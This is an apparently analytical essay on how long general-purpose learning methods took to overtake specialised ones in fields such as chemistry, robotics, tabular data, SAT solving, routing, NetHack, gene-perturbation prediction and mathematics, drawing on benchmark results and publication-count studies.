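| Convolutional networks (ImageNet, October 2012) | Predicting Go moves | December 2014 | 2 |
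| | Retinal photographs | Late 2016 | 4 |
| Transformers (translation, June 2017) | Language understanding | Mid-2018 | 1 |
| | Labelling images | October 2020 | 3.5 |
| | Protein structure | Late 2020 | 3.5 |
| | Robot control | December 2022 | 5.5 |

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without human help. The winners of the main competition in 2005 and 2006 used traditional game-tree search with an evaluation function that the program built for itself. *Simulation-Based Approach to General Game Playing* describes the Monte Carlo program that won in 2007, and every winner up to 2014 used the same kind of search. The method spread easily because random playouts need only the rules, which the competition supplied. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) reports benefits in a range of other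 domains.

Chemistry took much longer, about 11 years. To plan a synthesis, a program works backwards from the target molecule, splitting it into simpler ones until it reaches known building blocks. As in Go, there are many options at each step and no reliable way to score a half-finished plan. In *Towards "AlphaChem"*, Segler, Preuß and Waller (2017) guided the tree search with a neural network trained on nearly all published reactions, and it beat the usual search with hand-coded heuristics. A fuller version, *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (2017), used three networks and named AlphaGo as its inspiration. The lag is only 16 months if counted from AlphaGo's first professional win in October 2015. The end date is also debatable, since a review, *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), dates the chemistry result to its publication in *Nature* in 2018.

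*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) brought transformers to image labelling by introducing the Vision Transformer. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on about 300 million images, the largest version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 88.5% for the best convolutional network, and its pretraining took only about a fifth as much chip time as that network's.

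AlphaFold 2, the protein example, is only loosely a transformer, because DeepMind built its attention layers specifically for proteins. In *RT-1* (2022), Brohan, Brown and colleagues trained a transformer to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model succeeded 97% of the time on more than 700 instructions from its training, and did 25% better than the next best system on new ones. An earlier transformer, Gato, had effectively learned only one real-world robot task, stacking coloured blocks. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023) still judged such models unsuitable for deployment.

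The median lag in the table is three and a half years, but the cases were chosen in hindsight. They include only methods that eventually spread widely and fields where those methods won. The lag can't yet be measured in fields that haven't had a first win, and leaving them out makes the typical lag look too short. Choosing famous wins has the opposite effect, because obscure ones may have come earlier. For example, a convolutional network won a contest for finding dividing cells in slides of breast tissue in 2012, the same year as AlexNet. If that counts as the first win in medicine, the four-year lag almost disappears.

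### Counting papers that use the methods

Researchers have used publication records to track the spread of deep learning and AI, but they have counted papers in different ways. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, looked only at computer science and machine-learning statistics. They used an algorithm to sort the words in abstracts into topics, then counted papers that scored highly on either of two deep-learning topics. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020), in *Deep Learning in Science*, searched all the sciences for 30 phrases that tend to appear in the same contexts as "deep learning". Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, counted any abstract containing an AI term, even if the paper discussed AI without using it.

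Newer studies try to distinguish using AI from discussing it. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) used a language model to extract the methods reported in each abstract and classify which were AI. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined the sentences around each citation of a large pretrained model to judge whether the citing researchers had used the model.

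| Study | Corpus | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | About 134,000 papers on the preprint server arXiv | 3% before 2012, 15% afterwards |
| Bianchini and colleagues | Web of Science, 1990–2018 | In 2018: technology 2.6%, physical sciences 1.0%, life sciences and biomedicine 0.3% |
| Duede and colleagues | About 77 million papers in 20 fields, 1985–2022 | Nearly 9% in 2022 |
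| Castro-Torres and colleagues | 227 million works, 1960–2024 | In 2024: physical sciences and engineering 10.7%, life sciences 4.4%, health sciences 3.8%, social sciences and humanities 2.8% |
| Trišović and colleagues | 522,248 papers citing pretrained models | 0.06% of all publications in 2016, 1.5% in 2024 |

The studies agree more on when AI use took off than on how common it is. Castro-Torres and colleagues date the takeoff to around 2015 in the physical sciences and engineering and around 2016 elsewhere. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched titles and abstracts for 255 machine-learning techniques and also found a jump in 2015. These dates are three or four years after AlexNet, about the same lag as for retinal photographs. Common use takes longer to arrive. In the life sciences, the share that Bianchini and colleagues measured was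 growing by 47% a year in 2018, and at that rate it would take nine years to rise from 0.3% to 10%.

Much of the disagreement about how widely AI methods are used comes from differing definitions. Trišović and colleagues estimate that counting citations overstates the real use of pretrained models by 160%. Searching only abstracts can understate use. When Castro-Torres and colleagues checked about 348,000 *PLOS ONE* articles, they found AI methods in 2.1% of abstracts but 7.6% of full texts. Bianchini and colleagues' sample also includes many small, older-style neural networks. Of its 260,459 documents, a search for "deep learning" alone found only about 15,000.

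Counts of published papers can't show whether a new method performed better than the one it replaced. Researchers may adopt a method for other reasons, such as citations. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* that natural-science papers using AI received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers. The counts can also miss routine use, since a hospital or weather centre may use a neural network every day and publish nothing about it.

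Publication counts are more informative when they track rival methods within one field. *Citations Are Late* (2026) covers 39,116 papers on language processing. The share on recurrent networks fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while the share on transformers rose from zero to 47%. Benchmark scores moved the same way, so in this case the change in use probably reflects performance.

### What caused the delays

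Robot control lacked data. Language researchers could download their training text, but Brohan and colleagues needed recordings of people guiding robots through tasks. Collecting about 130,000 recordings took 13 robots and 17 months. The same problem seems to affect science generally. Hao and colleagues found that AI use concentrates on topics with plenty of data and is almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority.

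Hardware held back convolutional networks in the 1990s. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. According to Understanding AI, AlexNet's two graphics cards trained it hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could. Even on a processor only a hundred times slower, a one-week training run would take nearly two years, and researchers usually need many runs to get a design right.

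The main obstacle to using transformers in vision was adapting them to images. Self-attention compares every pixel with every other, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, requires about 2.5 billion comparisons in each layer. Researchers had been trying to avoid this since 2018, for instance by comparing only neighbouring pixels, but many of their designs were hard to run efficiently on existing chips. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each square as a word. This reduced the input to 196 squares and about 38,000 comparisons per layer, and the rest of the network could stay almost the same as in transformers used for translation.

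Robots needed a further adaptation because they have to react quickly. RT-1 had less than a tenth of a second for each decision, so Brohan and colleagues added a component that condensed each camera image from 81 elements to 8 before the transformer processed it.

Distrust among specialists slowed the return of neural networks to computer vision. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, recalls a mentor telling her in 2007 that she had "taken this idea way too far", and the 2009 conference that accepted her paper gave it only a poster presentation. People doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images. They also had some reason to distrust neural networks, because attempts to apply them to larger and more complex images had gone badly.

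Chemistry may have lagged because nobody was trying to apply the new methods there. Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem*, found that the people who develop AI rarely collaborate with those who apply it. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) describes a similar separation within neuroscience, where AI users form their own community and publish in a small set of journals. Segler worked at an institute of organic chemistry and Preuß in a department of information systems, so their team combined expertise that most teams don't. Others may have tried before them, though, because failed attempts often go unpublished.

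### How much of the delay hid unused ability

Computer vision was not yet a lagging domain in 1995, because large convolutional networks could not have worked. No computer of the time could have trained AlexNet, and nobody had the labelled images it needed. Fei-Fei Li and her student later calculated that university students would take more than 18 years to select and label the images. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, reduced this to two years.

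A rough way to separate this kind of delay from unused ability is to find when the last major ingredient of the winning system became available. During any delay after that date, the field may have had ability it wasn't using.

| Winning system | Total delay | Last major ingredient | Delay after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 23 years from invention | ImageNet, 2009 | 3 years |
| Vision Transformer | 3.5 years | Google's collection of 300 million images, 2017 | About 3 years |
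| Chemical synthesis planner | About 11 years | Tree search guided by deep networks, 2015 | About 1 year |
| RT-1 | 5.5 years | The component that condenses images, 2021 | 1 to 2 years |

By this count, an available ability went unused for only about a fifth of the combined delay. The true share could be higher, because some ingredients may have been convenient but not necessary. A robotics team might have managed with a cruder way of condensing images in 2019, and a company willing to pay for the demonstrations could have started collecting them in 2017. The share could also be lower, because the count doesn't treat steadily improving chips as a separate ingredient.

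The Vision Transformer comes closest to a case where the ability already existed and simply went unused. Google had both the transformer and the images by 2017, and needed only a simple change to the input. Yet the gain in accuracy was tiny, because convolutional networks had kept improving.

### Whether lags have shortened since 2020

The table of transfer lags can't show whether lags are getting shorter, because any win for transformers after 2020 automatically has a lag of more than three years. A fairer test needs a method whose first success was recent. Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, overtook earlier image generators in 2021. By early 2023, researchers had used them to beat previous methods in protein design and robot control, a lag of under two years in each. The table's lags for convolutional networks are two and four years. The difference suggests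 that lags are getting shorter, but diffusion models are a single example, also chosen in hindsight.

Researchers seem to learn about new methods faster than they used to. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the average time for an AI paper to reach 25 citations has fallen from about 1,150 days to 700. The average includes only papers that reach 25 citations, and its authors suspect that widely used datasets and benchmarks account for some of the change. A stronger reason to expect shorter lags is that researchers can apply current language models to a new field with almost no adaptation.

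Everyday use in science has not kept up with the development of new models. Trišović and colleagues found that the pretrained models scientists use are on average 3.3 years old in linguistics and chemistry and 6.0 years old in physics. In 2015, the average model scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average adopted one. Some of this gap is sensible, since an old, small network may be good enough for sorting microscope images. But Trišović and colleagues suggest that cost and technical difficulty also keep scientists from using larger models. Methods may therefore be achieving their first success in a field sooner without coming into common use any faster.

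## Fields where learned methods did not overtake engineered ones

Most of the cases so far ended with a learned method in the lead, which is partly why they are well known. A list of successes can't show how often the arrival of a general-purpose method produces a jump. If neural networks jumped ahead in ten fields, the history of those ten would look the same whether researchers had tried networks in 15 fields or in 200. The failures below show what can hold a method back, but they can't show how often jumps happen either, because people noticed them for being surprising. Learned methods that trail at first can also gain ground later. Engineered optical flow methods beat the first networks but later lost much of their lead, and something similar has been happening with tabular data since 2023.

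### Tables of data

In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a property. The task is usually to predict one column from the others. For years the standard tool was gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions about single columns, such as whether a house is larger than 100 square metres, and gives the same answer for all the rows that end up together. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, fitting each one to the errors that the earlier ones left:

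new prediction = old prediction + η × output of the next tree

Here η is a small number that scales down each tree's output. Suppose two small houses sold for 100 and 140 (in thousands) and two large ones for 300 and 340. The program starts by predicting the average, 220, for all four. The errors are −120, −80, 80 and 120, so a tree that splits the houses by size outputs −100 for the small ones and 100 for the large ones. With η at 0.5, the predictions become 170 and 270, and the program fits the next tree to the remaining errors.

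Boosted trees are also a general learning method, and the hand engineering is mostly in the input columns. So this was a comparison between an older general method and a newer one that had already outperformed other approaches in vision and language.

Deep learning did not overtake the older tree-based models on tabular data. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared the two on 45 datasets with up to 10,000 training rows, trying about 400 settings of each model on each dataset. The trees performed better at every tuning budget. To find out why, the researchers altered the data and measured how the gap changed. When they smoothed the target values in the training data, the trees became much less accurate and the networks hardly changed, which suggests that the real patterns were jagged and that the networks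 had been missing the jagged parts. Useless columns, which are common in real tables, also hurt ordinary networks more, because a network starts by combining all the columns, while a tree can leave a column out of its splits.

McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, found a smaller difference across 19 algorithms and 176 datasets. On many datasets, the difference was negligible or mattered less than lightly tuning the trees. The exception was TabPFN, a transformer that did better on average than every other algorithm even though it could use only 3,000 training rows.

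Pretraining has long been difficult for tables because they don't share features the way photographs share edges and textures. A column of ages in one table has nothing in common with a column of voltages in another. TabPFN's developers therefore generated millions of artificial tables from random cause-and-effect rules and trained the network to fill in missing answers. Given a new table, TabPFN takes all the training rows as input and predicts the unknown values without further training. Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a stronger version in *Nature* in January 2025. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it performed better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest older methods did after four hours of tuning.

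Later comparisons support this. *Position* (2026) describes TabArena, a regularly updated benchmark that ranks models by Elo on 51 datasets. Pretrained transformers lead it, according to *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026), although CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, still does very well without tuning.

*Beyond IID* (2026) extended the comparison to 142 datasets, including more awkward ones. The pretrained models were competitive or best on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventionally trained networks still led on larger tables and on grouped data, where a model might have to make predictions for a hospital that contributed no training rows. The result for large tables partly reflects practical limits, since the researchers ran two of the three pretrained models only up to 100,000 rows and filled in the missing scores with those of a basic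 random forest. Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, so they had no obvious reason to favour trees.

In 2022, tree-based models still generally beat neural networks on tabular data. Deep learning has since overtaken them on most small and medium-sized tables, about six years after the transformer's first success in translation.

### Solvers for logical formulas

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The formula is a list of clauses, and at least one condition in each clause must hold. Engineers use SAT solvers to check circuits and software.

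Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. Suppose a formula includes these three clauses:

- not *a*, or *b*
- not *a*, or *c*
- not *b*, or not *c*

The solver guesses that *d* is true, then that *a* is true. The first clause now forces *b* to be true and the second forces *c* to be true, but the third doesn't allow both. The solver traces the conflict back and finds that *a* alone caused it. It adds "not *a*" to the formula as a new clause and jumps back past the guess about *d*, which was irrelevant to the conflict. It will never try *a* again, whatever values the other variables have. On a large formula, one learned clause can rule out a huge number of combinations.

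The "learning" here is logical deduction within one formula, and people designed the rules for choosing variables, restarting and discarding old clauses. In 2018, Daniel Selsam and colleagues introduced NeuroSAT, a neural alternative trained on random formulas with up to 40 variables. It solved somewhat larger ones, but they didn't consider it competitive with ordinary solvers, which can handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. Predicting that a formula probably has no solution also isn't enough, because users need a proof. If a network only helps choose the next variable, its choices must be good enough to make up for the many guesses an ordinary solver could have made in the same time.

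Language models have had more success by rewriting the solvers' code. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) first built a simplified solver with separate modules, because established solvers were too tangled for the models to improve easily. A few months later, *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) let AI agents edit the full code of five solvers from 2024 over 70 rounds. In the paper's own test on the 400 formulas of the 2025 SAT Competition, the best edited solver solved 347, against 334 for the official winner.

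Yu and colleagues call that winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, human-designed. But Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) point out in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that its developers had also used language models to optimise existing code. According to the official results in Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, it solved 327 formulas and the runner-up solved 321. It solved ten more satisfiable formulas than the runner-up but four fewer unsatisfiable ones, so it led only in finding solutions.

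Green and colleagues also had an agent write a new solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37. These solvers beat the best of four competition winners on 64% of the families, and were about five times better on average when the time to check answers was included. One solver recognises puzzles about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them impossible by counting the rows. A solver that combined over a hundred prototypes won a track of the 2026 competition, apparently the one for satisfiable formulas. But the overall winner was a conventional solver, Kissat, combined with a tool for exploiting symmetry, which solved 276 formulas according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026).

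Here AI has replaced part of the engineers' work, but a learned method has not replaced the engineered one. The program that runs is still an explicit algorithm whose answers a separate checker can verify, and more than half of the specialists used conflict-driven search. Green and colleagues found that the agents drew on known algorithms rather than inventing new ones. Automating some of the engineering could still make a field improve faster, so solvers' performance might jump even though no neural network solves a formula.

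### Planning routes

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (2025) lists LKH, Keld Helsgaun's version of the Lin–Kernighan heuristic, among the most effective practical solvers for large maps. LKH starts with a complete tour and improves it by exchanging links between cities. The simplest exchange removes two links and reconnects the pieces the other way round. LKH considers chains of exchanges, and continues a chain as long as the total saving stays positive:

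| Step | Link removed | Link added | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

In this invented example, the second and third steps would each lengthen the tour on their own, but the whole chain shortens it by 2. LKH keeps the search fast by trying only a few promising links from each city.

*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested learned solvers on 228 standard maps. The figures below show how much longer each solver's tours were, on average, than the best known ones. DRHG, which repeatedly removes part of a tour and has a network rebuild it, had the best average among the learned solvers that completed every map. L2R builds a tour in a single pass. Random insertion is a simple rule that adds cities in random order, placing each where it lengthens the tour least.

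| Solver | Under 1,000 cities | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| DRHG (learned) | 0.10% | 1.46% | 4.46% |
| L2R (learned) | 5.89% | 9.22% | 8.52% |
| Random insertion | 10.60% | 15.32% | 16.37% |

DRHG took about a hundred times as long as LKH-3 on the smallest maps and over four times as long on the medium ones. It took a fifth of the time on the largest maps, so part of its gap there may come from stopping earlier.

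Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FrontierCO*, show how much the choice of test matters. The neural solver LEHD was reported to find tours 0.72% above the optimum on a standard benchmark. On their harder set, which includes maps with up to ten million cities, its average gap was 77%. They count a failed run as a gap of 100%, so much of that figure probably comes from runs that produced no tour.

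Researchers can generate as many training maps as they need, so a shortage of data can't be the explanation. But they mostly generate maps with evenly scattered cities, while real maps have clusters and empty regions. Large maps also strain the networks' memory. LKH needs no training examples, and it can calculate the exact effect of an exchange from a few distances.

Some engineered solvers now use learned parts. NeuroLKH uses a neural network to suggest links for LKH to try. In *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026), language models rewrote every component of another classical search method, and the result consistently beat a well-tuned version of the original.

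### NetHack

NetHack is a single-player, text-based game from 1987 in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon and starts over after dying. A winning game can take more than 100,000 steps. A 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted both neural agents and hand-written bots. The hand-written bots won by a wide margin, though none came close to finishing the game, according to *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022).

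The winner, AutoAscend, keeps a detailed record of the dungeon and follows a fixed plan. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) describes how it stays on the first floor until its character has gained enough experience, then descends quickly. AutoAscend also has routines for solving block-pushing puzzles and for obtaining the sword Excalibur from a fountain. A neural agent learning by trial and error would rarely find such a sequence of actions, because the reward comes only after many unrewarded steps.

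In *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus report that the hand-written bots' median score was over four times that of the neural agents. They tried to close the gap by training networks on games played by the bot AutoAscend, with labels for the strategy it was following at each moment. The best network beat earlier ones by 127% when it learned only from recorded games and by 25% when it could also learn by playing. It still fell short of the best bots, and using larger networks was not enough to close the gap.

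Language-model agents have since narrowed the gap. In *Agent Plasticity* (October 2026), Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues let agents review their games and write notes, strategies and small programs for their next attempts, without changing the underlying models. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 to 6,000 points. Most of the other models barely improved, and two got worse.

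AutoAscend's median in the 2021 competition was roughly 5,300, so the best language-model agent now scores in the same range, but that isn't enough to show it has overtaken AutoAscend. A few lucky games can pull a mean well above the median, and each of Singh and colleagues' rounds had only ten games. Score is also a poor measure of progress towards winning, as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) explains, and some researchers instead estimate how often human players who reached the same point went on to win. A fair test would run both programs under the same rules and compare them using those estimates.

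### Predicting the effects of gene changes

Biologists can switch genes on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Testing every combination of genes is impractical, so they want to predict the results. Several groups have pretrained large transformers on data from millions of cells, partly to make these predictions.

Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared five such models and two other deep networks with very simple predictions in 2025. One test used cells in which researchers had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The simplest serious competitor just adds the two separate effects:

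predicted change for A and B together = change for A + change for B

The additive rule sums the separate effects of activating two genes to predict their combined effect. If activating gene A raises another gene's activity by 1.0 on a logarithmic scale and activating gene B lowers it by 0.4, the predicted change for the pair is a rise of 0.6. Although the deep models could learn from half of the pairs and the additive rule used none of them, all the deep models had larger errors on the remaining pairs.

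Addition works well here because many genes barely interact, as *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) notes. Biologists are often most interested in the exceptions, where a pair does something that neither gene does alone, but the deep models couldn't identify those reliably either. For single genes that were absent from the training data, where addition is impossible, none of the models consistently beat a linear model or even the average effect of all the other genes.

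Results from 2026 mostly agree. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) lists several other benchmarks on which pretrained models did not reliably beat simple baselines. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), every model's predictions correlated only modestly with the measured changes in the largest dataset. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (November 2026) treats the strength of linear models as established and builds on it.

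*STRAND* (2026) presents an exception, a learned model that can distinguish the effects of different gene changes better than chance. It scored about 7.1 to 7.2, where guessing gives 5.0, while a linear baseline stayed at chance in every type of cell. The developers chose and built the baseline themselves, so the result is weaker evidence than an independent comparison, but it suggests that whether learned models outperform simpler ones depends on the measure. A prediction can have a low average error and still be nearly the same for every gene.

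### False wins over weak baselines

In gene prediction, deep models looked successful until someone compared them with a method based on simple addition. Researchers can easily make unfair comparisons, because they spend months tuning their own method and much less time on its competitors. Two reviews show how common this mistake has been.

In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural systems from leading conferences that recommend items such as films or products by predicting what a person will like. Only seven could be reproduced with reasonable effort. Properly tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had chosen, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat these simple methods but not always a well-tuned linear one. Most of the apparent progress in those papers was therefore not real, though large companies with far more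 data routinely use neural recommenders.

In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed machine-learning programs for solving the equations of fluid flow. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline. Some compared their network with an outdated method, and others with a good method run at far higher precision than necessary.

The second error can make a speed-up look much larger than it is. Suppose a network is 100 times faster than a conventional simulation on a fine two-dimensional grid, but less accurate. A grid four times coarser in each direction has 16 times fewer cells and typically allows time steps four times longer, so the conventional method runs 64 times faster. If it is then as accurate as the network, the network is only about 1.6 times faster.

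Ba and colleagues found the same habit in routing, where papers claimed to beat the best heuristics after comparing their networks with older heuristics or running LKH with unsuitable settings. Published wins are therefore a poor guide to how often learned methods overtake engineered ones. Open contests such as ImageNet and CASP are more trustworthy because developers of engineered systems enter their own work and have a strong incentive to tune it well.

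### Comparing the fields

| Field | Training data | Need for exact answers | Structure that simpler methods exploit | Past investment in them | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Often a few thousand rows, with no shared columns | Low | Separate, meaningful columns | High | Networks lead on small and medium tables |
| SAT | Unlimited artificial formulas | Absolute | Logical deduction | Very high | Engineered, partly AI-written |
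| Routing | Unlimited artificial maps | Low, but small gaps matter | Cheap, exact evaluation of changes | Very high | Engineered |
| NetHack | Unlimited play, rare rewards | Low | Known rules and strategies | Moderate | Unclear |
| Gene changes | Few measured combinations | Low | Effects that mostly add up | Almost none | Simple models, with exceptions |

Past investment is the most obvious explanation, and it fits SAT and routing, where specialists have refined their programs for decades. It doesn't fit gene changes, where the best way to predict a combined effect is to add up the individual effects. Abundant data isn't enough for learned methods to win. Artificial maps and formulas are easy to generate in large numbers, but networks trained on them do worse on real ones.

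Learned methods have had the most trouble overtaking engineered ones in SAT and routing, because in both a program can calculate the exact consequences of a step with very little computation. The chess program Stockfish still uses engineered search for the same reason.

Learned methods seem more likely to overtake engineered ones late in fields where the obstacle is a lack of data. TabPFN succeeded on tables when its developers found a way to generate suitable training examples, and optical flow networks improved greatly with better synthetic scenes. The same may happen in gene prediction if laboratories measure many more combinations, although more data would help little where the effects simply add up.

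## General-purpose language models entering specialist fields

When convolutional networks or transformers reached a new field, somebody there had to gather data, adapt the design and train a network. Segler and colleagues trained their chemistry planner on nearly all published reactions, and Brohan and colleagues spent 17 months recording robot demonstrations. Since 2025, language models have entered specialist fields with far less of this work. A company trains one model, and anybody can apply it to a new problem by describing the problem in a prompt and providing tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code.

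In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson says that older machine-learning methods required a "real engineering effort" from mathematicians. He can now do an experiment in 20 minutes that two years earlier would have taken him two weeks, though most of these experiments fail. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, writes that it should be enough to prompt a model with a link to an open problem and wait an hour or two.

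A user may need little expertise in the field. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes Anthropic's account of engineers with no formal security training who asked a Claude model to find software vulnerabilities overnight and had a working exploit by morning. But even when the prompt is simple, the result can depend on expertise in training the model, choosing the problem or verifying the answer.

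### Proposing, checking and revising

In October 2025, the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to work on whether an optimisation method proposed by Yurii Nesterov always converges to the lowest value of a function, a question that had been open for 42 years. According to Quanta Magazine, ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs, but their early steps were often sound. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later.

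Ryu did the checking himself. If a program can do it instead, the model can repeat the loop hundreds of times without help. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of being right and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.98^100 = 87%

Without a reliable check, the user would have 100 answers, about two of them correct. Even a check that wrongly accepts only 5% of bad answers would let through about five bad answers with the two good ones. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a failed check often shows what to fix.

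| Field | What the model proposes | Cheap check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs | Lean verifies every step | Whether the formal statement matches the original problem |
| Rebuilding game code | Source code | Compile it and compare it with the original program | Whether people can read the code |
| Historical ciphers | A key | See whether it produces readable text | Other keys that also produce readable text |

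In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, Breen (2026) lists what makes a problem suitable for general-purpose language models, including digitised data and experts who have already identified the open questions. He considers it most important that people can clearly prove or disprove a solution.

### From AlphaProof to general models

AlphaProof, a 2024 DeepMind system built for mathematics, combined a language model with a search similar to AlphaZero's and learned by trying to prove millions of statements in Lean. People translated the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Some solutions took up to three days.

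In July 2025, general language models from OpenAI and DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. That was only one more problem than AI systems had solved the year before. The larger change was that nobody had to translate the questions into the proof language Lean or build a system around it.

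Within a year, AI models were also solving research problems. In a February 2026 challenge called First Proof, they solved more than half of ten unpublished research questions. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems together passed seven of ten in the June round. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

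Systems built for mathematics have also continued to produce results. AlphaEvolve, a hybrid system, uses DeepMind's general model Gemini to write programs and an evolutionary search to improve them. Four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in 2025. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23 cases and matched it in 36. The mathematicians estimated that an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, while AlphaEvolve took a day or two.

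### Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems

Early announcements left out failed attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from Astra, then an unreleased model, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that each solution cost under $2,000, but that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent this much on without solving them. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

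According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI said in its next release, on 6 October, that it had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. It published 722 papers with results on 372 of them, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

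Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from one AI agent given a single prompt. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per published result was about eleven times as high, or $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months a research problem can take.

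The most famous result in the release, on the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, certain zeros of a function all have real part 1/2, and the model proved that none has real part above 7/8. About six weeks later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's Claude models proved the full hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that Lean's community certified that proof the next day.

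### How far mathematics moved above its trend

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, gives the broadest count so far. The analysis ranks mathematical problems by how often papers mention them, then counts when people or AI systems resolved the top 100. They resolved 32 in the six months to December 2026, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for one year was four.

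There were at most 31 resolutions in 34 years, or about 0.9 a year. At that rate, another 32 would have taken at least 35 years. They took half a year, so by this rough estimate they came at least 34 years early. At mathematicians' record pace of four a year, 32 resolutions would have taken eight years, so they would have come seven and a half years early. The long-run average is the more natural baseline, and it makes this a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

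Counting papers that mention a problem favours problems with well-known names. It may also understate past progress, because papers stop discussing a problem as open once somebody has solved it. The count gives an obscure technical question the same weight as the Riemann hypothesis, and it does not separate solutions found by AI alone from those that people found with AI's help. The pace cannot last long on a fixed list, because at 64 problems a year, those still open would be solved within about a year.

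Counterexamples don't explain the jump, though they might be easier for a model to find by brute search. Among the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's release (78 of 372).

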